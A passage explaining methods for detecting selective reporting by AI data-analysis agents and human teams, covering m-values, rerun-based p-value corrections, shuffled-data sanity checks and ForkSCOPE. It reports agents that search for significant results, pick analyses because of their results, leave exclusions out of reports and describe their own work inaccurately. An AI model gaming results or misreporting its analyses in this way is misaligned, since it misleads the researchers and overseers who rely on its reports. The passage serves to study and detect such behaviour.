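To calculate m, find the share of specifications with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, then double the smaller share. For example, if 60 of 4,000 specifications give results at or below the reported one, that share is 0.015 and m is 0.03. If the reported result were a random draw from the same specifications, m would be below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

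The difficulty lies in obtaining the acceptable specifications, since researchers rarely record the models they drop. Miao and colleagues generate them with agents, in a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data, and writes personas for, against and neutral toward the hypothesis.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data over many rounds and log every specification.
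3. Other agents repair faulty standard errors and reject specifications with serious errors.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution. Its middle 95% is the Agentic Bootstrap interval.
5. The m-value of any reported result is then twice the share of the reference distribution in the smaller tail.

Each agent run cost about $1.68, so the reference distribution for the immigration question cost about $100. Researchers can reuse the distribution for every published result on the same question and data.

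Miao and colleagues compared results by z-score. The interval across acceptable analyses ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so it included both strongly significant negative effects and significant positive ones. In effect sizes, this interval was 0.040 wide, while the confidence interval of a single analysis was 0.014 wide on average. On this question, the choice of analysis created much more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents.

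Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 models from 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their models at random from the agents' distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, or about 121 models. Among human models with a significant result, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant models. Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting.

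One anti-immigration team had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Its estimate was −0.35, which means each extra percentage point of immigrants would reduce support for welfare by 35 points, and three extra points would eliminate it. A reader who knows the subject would doubt this estimate even without the m-value.

### What a small m-value can show

A result with a small m-value is unusual among the results from the agents' specifications. This suggests selective reporting only if careful people with no preference for any result would have chosen specifications from roughly the same distribution. There are several reasons to doubt that they would have.

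About a fifth of the human models used statistical methods that never appeared in the agents' specifications. A careful analyst who chose one of these methods in advance could get a small m-value because no agent had tried it, as with the volatility adjustment that few of the market agents tried. The other four-fifths also overlap less than that figure suggests, because Miao and colleagues compared only the type of model, and two analysts can use the same type with different countries, years and controls. In the #fincap experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the AI estimates on complex tasks were also systematically shifted relative to the human ones.

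The human effect sizes vary far more than the agents'. According to Borjas and Breznau, the middle 80% of human estimates span 0.123, about three times the width of the agents' middle 95%. Part of this difference may come from how each project converted its estimates to a common scale. But the choice of statistic is another analysis choice, because many more human results would probably have looked extreme if the m-values had used effect sizes instead of z-statistics.

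Standard errors that are too small may explain some of the extreme z-statistics. The agents corrected the standard errors in the logged specifications, but Miao and colleagues describe no such correction for the human models. The data contain about 1,400 respondents for each combination of country and survey year, and all of them share the same immigration figure. By the formula for clustered data used earlier for the soccer players, a correlation of only 0.01 within these groups makes the correct standard error nearly four times as large. A z-statistic of −12.2 that ignored the clustering would shrink to about −3.1, well inside the agents' interval. Fewer than one in five human models used a multilevel model to account for these groups, although others may have accounted for them in another way. Some of the small m-values could therefore reflect poor standard errors, which are a different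 fault from selective reporting.

The reference distribution also depends on who assembles it. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme negative result look ordinary without any change to the data or the report. Suppose such a persona adds 1,000 specifications to the earlier example, and 100 of them lie at or below the reported estimate. The count then rises from 60 in 4,000 to 160 in 5,000, and m rises from 0.03 to 0.064. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and recommend publishing the personas, instructions and models behind each m-value.

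A second reference distribution, built with Codex as a check, agreed with the first on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human models, compared with the 77% expected if each had flagged 13.5% of models at random. But about 63 models changed category, which is a lot compared with the 121 that the first distribution flagged. Both distributions used the same general procedure, so comparing them does not test whether that procedure suits human researchers.

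The reported p-values for the excess of extreme human results, all far below one in a billion, exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The test treats the 897 models as independent, but they came from 42 teams. If one team used an unusual measure in 30 models, that measure alone could make all 30 results extreme.

The m-value also misses some selective reporting. The agents' interval runs from −5.3 to 2.9, so a team could try 20 models, report only the one with a z-statistic of −2.5, and still have an unremarkable m-value. Because the interval includes a z-statistic of −4 but not 4, researchers who search for negative effects are less likely to be noticed than those who search for positive ones.

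Finally, an unusual analysis may be better than the common ones. In the human project, researchers rated one another's designs without seeing the results, and moderate teams got higher scores than teams at either end. Borjas and Breznau caution that the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional design may be closer to the truth. In the eye hospital data, for example, most runs without a detailed plan wrongly left out 184 eyes, so the correct cohort was unusual. If that error had changed the results, an m-value based on those runs would have flagged the correct analysis.

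A small m-value therefore justifies asking for the analyst's code and reasoning, but it is weak evidence for an accusation. When an agent produced the report, its log is better evidence. A reader can use the log, without a reference distribution, to see whether the reported model was the first one the agent tried or the ninety-eighth, and what the agent had already seen when it chose that model.

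### Why belief had more effect here

A stated belief alone had little effect on the estimates in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues and by Alizadeh and colleagues. This is probably because their agents completed the task in one session, without ten required rounds of revision. The log shows that the agents of Miao and colleagues also had almost no gap in round 1. Their beliefs had an effect once they could react to earlier results, and again when they had to choose one model out of 100.

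The instructions probably contributed too. Each of the ten rounds began by reminding the agent to recall its perspective on the question. The personas also went further than calling a hypothesis plausible. They described a scientist with strong views and encouraged the agent to rely on its own judgment about which findings were important. None of the three repeat experiments removed the reminders or reduced the number of rounds, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

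The experiments also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates an agent produced, which would hide bias in which estimate the agent chose as its main finding. They also compared a single persona with ordinary instructions, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposing personas, which should roughly double the gap if each persona shifts the results equally.

Personas may have less effect on current models. Gunsilius and colleagues, whose method reruns an agent on parts of the data to correct its p-value, report that the latest generation appears to resist steering by personas. This is good news for anyone who uses such an agent for research, but it complicates the Agentic Bootstrap, which relies on personas to push agents into different parts of the analysis space. If the personas stop working, the logged specifications will probably become more alike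 and the interval narrower. The same human result could then get a smaller m-value just because the agents had become harder to influence.

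## Rerunning an agent to see whether results guided its choices

To calculate an m-value, researchers keep the data fixed and use personas to push agents toward different analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues instead keep the agent and its instructions fixed, rerun it on different data, and check whether it still picks the same analysis when that analysis gives a weaker result. They use the answer to correct the p-value the agent first reported. Their method works without personas, a list of reasonable specifications or a log of what the agent tried.

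### Teenagers or adults

In one example, a researcher asks an agent whether a higher minimum wage affected employment, and the agent can study either teenagers or adults. Each group gives a different hypothesis, so an agent that looks at the data before choosing a group is choosing its hypothesis with the same data it will use to test it.

Suppose the policy affected neither group and the agent's code for each group has no errors. The agent is more likely to report the result for teenagers when that result looks strong. If the p-value for teenagers is p, the agent reports their result with probability 1 − p, which is 95% when p is 0.05 and 20% when p is 0.80.

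In 10,000 such datasets, about 500 will have a p-value of 0.05 or less for teenagers, because a valid p-value falls in that range 5% of the time when there is no effect. The agent reports teenagers in 487.5 of those 500 on average, and in 5,000 of the 10,000 overall. The false-positive rate among its reports on teenagers is therefore 487.5/5,000, or 9.75%, although the test's nominal rate is 5%. Each calculation is correct, but the rate rises because the agent is more likely to report teenagers when their p-value is low.

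Selective inference is the statistical problem of testing a hypothesis that was chosen using the same data. Most existing methods require a known selection rule, such as "report the largest of ten estimates". Nobody can write down such a rule for a language model, but researchers can restart an agent with no memory of its earlier work, which they can't do with a human analyst.

### From reruns to a corrected p-value

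The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, u. It also saves a program that repeats only the chosen analysis, and states its model, hypothesis, population, outcome and sample restrictions.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the program gives a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable ones, where it gives a larger p-value.
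4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subsample from the beginning, with the original instructions.
5. Each copy states its own analysis. Only then does it see the original statement and decide whether the two match.
6. The researcher calculates the share of matches among the favourable subsamples, a₁, and among the unfavourable ones, a₀.

The corrected p-value is

H = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

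Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and picks the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of unfavourable ones. If there were no effect, 300 of 10,000 datasets would give a p-value of 0.03 or less. The agent would report this analysis in 180 of those datasets and in 2,425 of the other 9,700. Of these 2,605 reports, 180, or 6.9%, would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.069, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

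Gunsilius and colleagues call the ratio of the corrected to the reported p-value the selection multiplier. Here it is 2.3. A multiplier of 1 means the agent's choice did not depend on how significant the analysis looked. The multiplier can be below 1 if the agent tends to avoid an analysis when its result is strong.

The same published result can deserve very different corrections. As a check, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it which selection rule to follow. Under each of three rules, the agent reported the same regression from the full data, with p = 0.026:

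- When the rule was to report that regression whatever the result, the corrected p-value stayed at 0.026.
- When the rule was to report the most negative of the 108 results, it rose to 0.035.
- When the rule was to report that regression only if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative, it rose to 0.366.

Gunsilius and colleagues could calculate the right answers in this case, because they knew the rules, and these were 0.026, 0.038 and 0.350.

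### Why the reruns use subsamples

Statisticians often imitate new data with the bootstrap, which draws records at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The duplicates are harmless for many calculations, but an agent can see them and might delete them as data-entry errors, which it would not have done with the original file. Only about one in 18,600 bootstrap samples of the 12 people in the wage example would contain no duplicates.

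Subsampling draws fewer records without repeating any. If the records are independent, a random 200 of 2,000 people look exactly like a new study of 200 people. But agents in early experiments noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the file, and they spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two numbers. Gunsilius and colleagues then changed the numbers in the documentation to fit each subsample.

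Running the saved program costs almost nothing, while rerunning the agent is slow and expensive. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as executing it. The researcher can therefore use the saved program to sort many subsamples, then rerun the agent where doing so improves the estimate most.

### Data with no effects to find

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial randomly assigned half of its 2,000 participants to the programme and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, after 6 and 12 months. In the instructions, the researchers fixed the statistical method and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agent could choose the outcome, follow-up point, participants and covariates.

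Claude Opus 5.5 reported a false significant finding 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The code did not cause these errors, since programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote for a variant of this task gave false positives on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets that contained no effect.

The instructions put some pressure on the agents, since a team that needs a compelling finding does not want to hear there is none. But the instructions also required the agents to discuss the alternatives and the exploratory nature of the finding, and never mentioned significance.

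Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the correction to GPT-6-Luna's results. They also tried it on data from three published economics studies. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of these and added an invented treatment in the third, so again there was no real effect to find.

| Data | Datasets | Significant as reported | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated employment programme | 99 | 98% | 5.1% |
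| Workplace wellness programme | 34 | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information for mothers | 34 | 97% | 0% |
| Survey of ethical consumers | 34 | 94% | 8.8% |

A result counts as significant after correction only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the corrected p-value is below 0.05. This accounts for the limited number of reruns.

These rates are close to 5%, but 5.1% is five datasets out of 99, which would also fit a true rate of 2% or 11%. The correction was unavailable for 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, because the agent never chose the original analysis again in 640 reruns on each. These 19 datasets were counted as not significant. The other three agents' findings were not corrected, so the evidence that the method works on this task comes from one model.

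A test that rejected everything an agent found would also produce few false positives, so Gunsilius and colleagues checked that the corrected test still detects real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%. An open-ended search therefore misses real effects more often, and a researcher who already knows which outcome matters would do better to name it in the instructions.

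### The minimum wage in New Jersey

In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Card and Krueger's data to GPT-6-Luna, asked it to explore several defensible analyses, and told it to lead with the most statistically compelling one.

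The agent reported that the increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger had estimated 2.30 (p = 0.055). One of the main differences between the analyses was that Card and Krueger counted managers as employees and the agent did not.

The agent was then rerun on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with three stronger models.

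| Agent | Reported p | Same analysis, favourable subsamples | Same analysis, unfavourable subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Sonnet had the highest reported p-value but the lowest corrected one. Only its result stayed significant after accounting for uncertainty from the reruns. GPT-6-Luna's did not, because its upper limit was 0.052.

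In 97% of its reruns, Sonnet did not lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but it behaved much the same when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. On the simulated employment programme, however, the same model reported false findings 74% of the time. A multiplier measured on one task therefore gives little reason to trust the agent on another.

The reruns also show that GPT-6-Luna's choices of employment measure and adjustment for restaurant chain followed the results most closely. The agent chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result on a given subsample as when it did not, and one option 12.6 times as often. It also had a default employment measure, which left out managers, and used it 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

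Reviewing the analyses one by one would not have caught this. An AI reviewer, with a second model auditing its verdicts, judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

### A finding the client did not want

The second application reused the immigration data. A fictional team that favoured more open immigration asked GPT-6-Luna for a short brief that led with "the most compelling finding" on whether immigration erodes support for social programmes. The agent reported that where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012). The team would have hoped for the opposite result.

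According to its log, the agent fitted the same model to six survey questions, found a negative estimate for each, and chose the one about unemployment because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Earlier in the log, the agent had described the comparison as a check that would not affect its choice.

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, so that each country's respondents stayed together. The agent picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier was 2.42 and the corrected p-value was 0.030, which was still significant after allowing for the number of reruns. So an agent can choose an analysis because of its result and still have reasonable evidence for it.

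The m-value of this result was an unremarkable 0.23, because many of the agents' other analyses gave similar or more negative results.

### Corrections by the agents themselves

Agents often adjust for the number of tests they have run without being asked. The usual adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction, a refinement of it, gives the same result for the smallest p-value. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

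But the number 26 also depends on the data. A valid correction needs a list that the analyst fixed in advance and that includes every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. GPT-6.1-Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests when it analysed subsamples, and it reported 129 different analyses across all its reruns. Correcting for 38 or more tests would already raise the p-value to 1. The agent's list was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, but long enough for the correction to eliminate a finding whose p-value was 0.053 when estimated from the reruns.

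Agents also apply their corrections inconsistently and rarely put them first in their reports. The next table covers the simulated programme with no effects. Its last three columns cover only reports with a significant finding.

| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Median number of tests stated | Corrected for them | Corrected result in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
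| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Someone who read a whole report would often find the warning. But the agents never submitted the corrected p-value as their main result, so anyone who collected the main results automatically would get the false findings.

GPT-6.1-Sol's inconsistent corrections for multiple testing affected whether it kept real effects. It reported the same analysis in all 49 simulated datasets with a moderate effect, but corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 effects, whereas 39 would have been kept under a correction based on how often it selects that analysis.

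### What the correction takes for granted

Subsampling needs independent units, such as people, restaurants or whole countries, and the researcher has to keep related records together. The method does not yet cover time series or spatial data, so it could not be applied to the ten years of SPY prices. Treating 46 countries as independent is also questionable, since neighbouring countries share economic shocks and migration routes.

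The original p-value must also be valid for an analysis fixed in advance. New Jersey's law applied to every restaurant in the state at once, so anything else that affected business in New Jersey that year could look like an effect of the minimum wage. Rerunning the agent would not reveal this problem, or a mistake that the agent makes every time. For example, an agent that always left out the same 184 eyes from the hospital data would have a multiplier of 1.

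The correction also assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. The guarantee holds only in the limit, as the dataset grows and the subsample becomes a vanishing share of it. In practice, a large subsample contains the chance patterns that led the agent to its analysis, while a small one can hide the patterns it responded to. An effect three times its standard error in the full data is typically about one standard error in a tenth of the data. An agent that chose to analyze teenagers because of such an effect might choose almost at random in the reruns, and the correction would then be too small.

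In the simulations, AI agents had error rates near 5% with subsamples of 10% of the data. The two applications used subsamples of 35% and 37%, so the simulations provide weaker support for the corrected p-values in those applications.

The agent also has to repeat the same analysis often enough for the repeats to be counted. With instructions like "find me something interesting", it may choose a new analysis each time, and the reruns would then provide very little evidence about whether results guided its choices.

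Finally, the test assumes that no human revises the instructions after seeing results. Suppose a researcher dislikes the first report and asks the agent to leave out managers. The agent then leaves them out in every rerun, because the new instructions require it. The multiplier is close to 1 even though the result guided the choice, because the researcher made that choice and the reruns repeat only the agent's part. The same problem arises when a user starts ten runs and publishes the best one.

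Even when all these conditions hold, the method corrects the p-value but not the estimate. If the agent chose its analysis partly because the effect looked large, the estimate of 2.97 jobs per restaurant is probably too high, and we can't tell from the corrected p-value by how much.

### An exclusion that the agent does not mention

The count of matches relies on agents describing their analyses accurately, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". The instructions for comparing two analyses are to trust the statements describing them and not to infer anything from the code. In the minimum-wage study, a separate AI reviewer made the final comparisons, but it too worked from the statements.

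Six of the 410 restaurants in the data had closed permanently by the second survey, and the file records them as having no employees. An agent that keeps every restaurant with complete employment counts has 391 restaurants, including those six, while an agent that keeps only restaurants that answered the second survey has 385. The choice matters because the closed restaurants represent lost jobs, and dropping them changes the estimand to the effect on restaurants that survived.

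Suppose the original code drops the closed restaurants, but the agent's statement mentions only "restaurants with complete employment counts". In some reruns, the agent keeps the closed restaurants but describes its sample in the same words. These reruns count as matches because the statements agree, even though they tested a different hypothesis.

In the earlier example, the agent picked the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 25% of unfavourable ones, and the corrected p-value was 0.069. Suppose that on another 30% of the unfavourable subsamples it kept the closed restaurants without saying so. The apparent match rate on unfavourable subsamples would rise to 55%, and the corrected p-value would fall to 0.033. Almost all of the correction would be lost, and the result would look significant again. The error is worst when the agent drops the closed restaurants mainly because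 that helps the result, which is the behaviour the method is meant to detect.

Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a stronger model review the matches when the analysis agent is weak. This helps correct careless comparisons, but it cannot find an exclusion that neither statement mentions. Running both programs on the full data and comparing which records they keep would be a better check and would take little compute.

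The opposite mistake, missing true matches, does less damage. The corrected p-value depends only on the ratio of a₁ to a₀, so if the reviewer misses half of the true matches in each group, the p-value stays the same but becomes less precise.

The comparison also excludes, by design, how the agent calculated its standard errors. In the soccer data, clustering by player could turn a significant result into an insignificant one. If an agent chose between clustered and ordinary standard errors by looking at the p-value, the comparison would count its choices as the same every time. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that agents do not do this, and leave the problem for later work.

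### Checking the verdict instead of the p-value

A simpler use of reruns is to check whether an agent's conclusion depends on the data at all. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, had GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any relationship between columns.

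Each of these runs also included one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, swapped the column names around, told the agent beforehand that the answer was yes, or told it beforehand that the answer was no.

An affirmative conclusion had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be clearly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 20%. Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on schools, had an average of 55.8 but an overlap of 28%, so the agent's mildly affirmative answer was hard to distinguish from its answers on shuffled data.

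Failing both checks does not mean that the agent did poor work, since the right answer may be no. The 20% limit is also a choice, and the schools dataset would have passed with a limit of 30%. Shuffling each column separately can create impossible records, such as a retired six-year-old, and an agent that notices them may act more cautiously than it would with realistic data.

These checks need about 200 runs per question, compared with 3,000 in the minimum-wage study, and they do not require anyone to decide whether two analyses match. But they test only the verdict, so an agent could pass both with a p-value that overstates the evidence. It could search for the most significant specification in every run, answer yes each time on the real data, and find less in the shuffled data.

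### How quickly findings about agents age

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the persona experiment on immigration. With Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one, similar to the original results. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that suited its persona. They also found that the public data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country, probably because of a faulty merge. They rebuilt the file, and the results for Sonnet 4.6 changed little.

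Other findings have faded in the same way. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The other claims persisted (16%) or grew stronger (6%). Most of the claims that faded did so within 15 months of publication. Widely cited claims may be unusually striking, with larger effects that have more room to shrink, so the rate for ordinary findings could be lower.

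AI judges' tendency to prefer their own work is one of the effects that grew, so any study in which a model reviews its own analyses calls for caution. A model that has lost one bias may also keep another. GPT-6-Luna, for example, ignored its personas but still searched for significant results.

A result can still hold after the model it was tested on has been replaced. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It recommends updating only the claims that depend on current models. The 54% false-finding rate for Opus 5.5 is one of these, since the next model may do better or worse. The 9.75% in the example of teenagers and adults is arithmetic and applies to any analyst who chooses in that way.

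## Recovering unstated decisions from code and reports

The rerun correction relies on agents' descriptions of their own analyses, so it can miss an exclusion that appears only in the code. Comparing the code with the report can reveal such exclusions.

The extra work is worthwhile because a report alone gives a reviewer little evidence to work with. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI systems that design machine learning experiments, run them and write papers about them. Both systems occasionally invented datasets or used only part of the data provided, without disclosing this in the paper. An AI auditor that looked for methodological flaws using only the paper was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

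*ForkSCOPE*, by Arjun Balaji, Batuhan Duru Yeltekin and Tian Zheng of Columbia University, compares code with reports across hundreds of analyses at once. The name refers to both the paper and the software it describes.

### From lines of code to forks

ForkSCOPE starts with the final script and written report of each analysis, and uses language models for most of its judgments. It assigns every line of the script either to a decision or to a non-decision category, such as opening files or drawing charts. It divides the report into claims, and then looks for the claims that describe each decision. For an invented script on the soccer question, the result might look like this:

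| Line of the script | Decision? | Matching sentence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Open the data file | No | |
| Drop players with no skin-tone rating | Yes | "We analysed players with complete data." |
| Average the scores of the two raters | Yes | None |
| Count averages above the midpoint as dark skin, the rest as light | Yes | "We compared players with dark and light skin." |
| Save a chart | No | |

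Averaging the two scores is a silent decision because the report doesn't mention it. ForkSCOPE also looks for misalignments, where the report describes a decision differently from how the code implements it. For example, the script counts players on the midpoint as having light skin, so the report would be misaligned if it stated that those players were left out.

Two scripts can do the same thing with different code. For example, one might drop players whose rating is missing, while another keeps only players who have a rating. ForkSCOPE merges two actions into a single option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. It keeps "above the midpoint" and "at or above the midpoint" separate, because players exactly on the midpoint would change groups. In doubtful cases, ForkSCOPE keeps actions separate, since a wrong merge would make analyses appear to agree when they had made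 different choices.

ForkSCOPE groups options under one fork if they are rivals, meaning that one competent analyst could not do both in one script. For example, no analyst can drop unrated players and also give them estimated ratings in the same main model, so these options share a fork. Clustering the standard errors belongs to a different fork because an analyst can do that and also drop unrated players. Declared robustness checks are an exception to the test, since in them an analyst deliberately repeats the main analysis with a different option.

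As a safeguard, ForkSCOPE separates options that appear together in two or more analyses. This could wrongly separate rival options if agents try them in one script without labelling them as robustness checks, because the options would then look compatible. ForkSCOPE asks a person to decide on merges it cannot settle, and saves the answers so that others can check them.

### 317 forks in the soccer data

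Balaji and colleagues tried the software on analyses of whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. They took 207 Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, covering all five personas, and kept the 204 with a report of usable length. They could add only 19 human teams from the original study, because the others had not deposited a script.

The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, or about 18 each. ForkSCOPE merged these into 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses, and just 17 were both common and contested.

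A fork counted as common if at least 25% of analyses reached it, and as contested if its effective number of options was above 1.5. This number is 1/Σp², where p is the share of analyses that chose each option. An even split between two options gives 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.2. Balaji and colleagues also treat never reaching the fork as an option, so if half the analyses reach a fork and all of those make the same choice, the effective number is still 2. Some of the 17 may therefore count as contested only because many analyses never reached them.

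The total of 317 is also approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping of options into forks ten times, the number of forks varied between roughly 281 and 317. The groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.62, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. Because the software keeps actions separate when it is unclear whether they belong together, 317 is probably too high.

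The common forks were much more stable. In two complete builds from the same files, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared identically in the other. Most of the instability is in the rare forks, which is a drawback for anyone looking for mistakes. In the brain-activity study, for instance, only one run of three kept 12 recording sessions instead of 44.

Balaji and colleagues also compared the combined map with one built from the agents alone. The index for forks was 0.76, so adding the human teams changed the map no more than repeating the grouping did. They see this as a promising sign that people and agents face similar decisions. But the human teams supplied only 19 of the 223 analyses, so the map would probably have looked much the same even if those teams had worked quite differently.

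### How much a report leaves out

Around 7% to 9% of the decisions were silent, so the report on an average analysis, with 18 decisions, never mentions one or two of them. These omissions occurred even though the agents had instructions under all five personas to document their methodological choices. But the strong confirmation-seeking persona also included an instruction not to mention that the exercise was a stress test.

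A second measure, recall, is the share of the decisions in the code that a reader can recover from the report alone. It was about 0.64 for agents and 0.53 for human teams. A reader without the code would therefore miss about 36% of an agent's decisions, although only 7% to 9% were silent.

The gap probably comes from vague sentences. In the invented script, the midpoint rule does not count as silent, because the report mentions comparing dark with light skin. Someone with the code can match that sentence to the rule, but someone with only the report cannot tell that players on the midpoint count as having light skin. The silent rate can therefore be low even when nobody could repeat the analysis from the report.

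Reports can also be wrong about the decisions they mention. The description agreed with the code for 92% of the agents' recovered decisions and 85% of the human teams'. Multiplying these figures by recall suggests that a reader could correctly reconstruct about 59% of an agent's decisions and 45% of a human team's. This does not establish that agents document their work better than people do, because the sample included only 19 human analyses, and Balaji and colleagues warn that the software recovers decisions less reliably from human analyses.

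The silent rate roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the reader from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they have not established which model's reading is more accurate. Two careful people could also disagree, because whether a sentence like "we analysed players with complete data" covers a particular exclusion is partly a matter of judgment. The figure of 7% to 9% is evidence that silent decisions occur regularly, but it is too uncertain to use for comparing one agent with another.

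The rate also weights every decision equally, whether it turns off warning messages or removes hundreds of players. Balaji and colleagues looked at how the choices related to the results to see which ones might matter.

### Forks linked to the verdict

They fitted a model that predicted each agent's verdict from its choices at 36 forks, including some rare ones. They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A fork's score is the average improvement in the model's fit when that fork is added, taken over every order in which the forks could be added. These are some of the highest-scoring forks, including the main ones in data preparation:

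| Fork | Score | p |
|---|---|---|
| How to estimate standard errors | 0.115 | below 0.001 |
| What to do with players who have no skin-tone rating | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Whether to treat skin tone as a scale or split it into groups | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| How to drop records with missing values | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| What to do with the middle skin-tone category | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| How to group player positions | 0.021 | 0.240 |

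The agent's treatment of the middle category could change the result. Suppose players with light skin get 3 red cards per 1,000 games, and players in the middle and dark categories get 4. If the agent leaves out the middle category, the difference between dark and light is 1 card per 1,000 games. If it counts the middle category as light, and the light and middle groups have played equally many games, the difference falls to 0.5. The estimand also changes, because "light" now includes players from the middle category.

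The ratings came from photographs, so players without a usable photograph have no rating. These players may be less well known or have played fewer games. Dropping them limits the analysis to players whose pictures were easier to find. Filling in a rating keeps them in the analysis but requires guessing the characteristic under study.

With 36 forks, one or two would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none were related to the verdict. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0014. The fork for standard errors meets it, but the fork for the middle category narrowly misses and the fork for missing ratings clearly misses, so the evidence on data preparation is suggestive at best. The model also fits new runs less well than the runs it was built on, with R² falling from 0.49 to 0.29 in cross-validation.

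Even a strong link would not prove that a choice changed the verdict, because nobody assigned the choices at random. The agents' personas could have influenced both the choice and the verdict. Suppose 100 sceptical agents support the hypothesis 20% of the time and 100 enthusiastic agents support it 80% of the time, whatever they do with unrated players. If 80 of the sceptics and 20 of the enthusiasts drop those players, support will be 32% among agents that dropped them and 68% among agents that kept them. The 36-point gap comes entirely from the personas. Choices also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

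The same choices predicted the size of the estimated effect much less well, with a cross-validated R² of 0.08 for the logarithm of the odds ratio, compared with 0.31 for the z-statistic. This fits with the high score for standard errors, which can change a verdict without changing the estimate. Most of the variation in the agents' estimates remains unexplained, even with a list of choices drawn from their own code.

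### A fixed list or one built from the code

Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in the same 207 runs using a fixed list of 21 categories. Of the 1,120 extracted items, 33% (about 370, or nearly two per run) did not fit any category, so anyone who relied on the list would have overlooked them.

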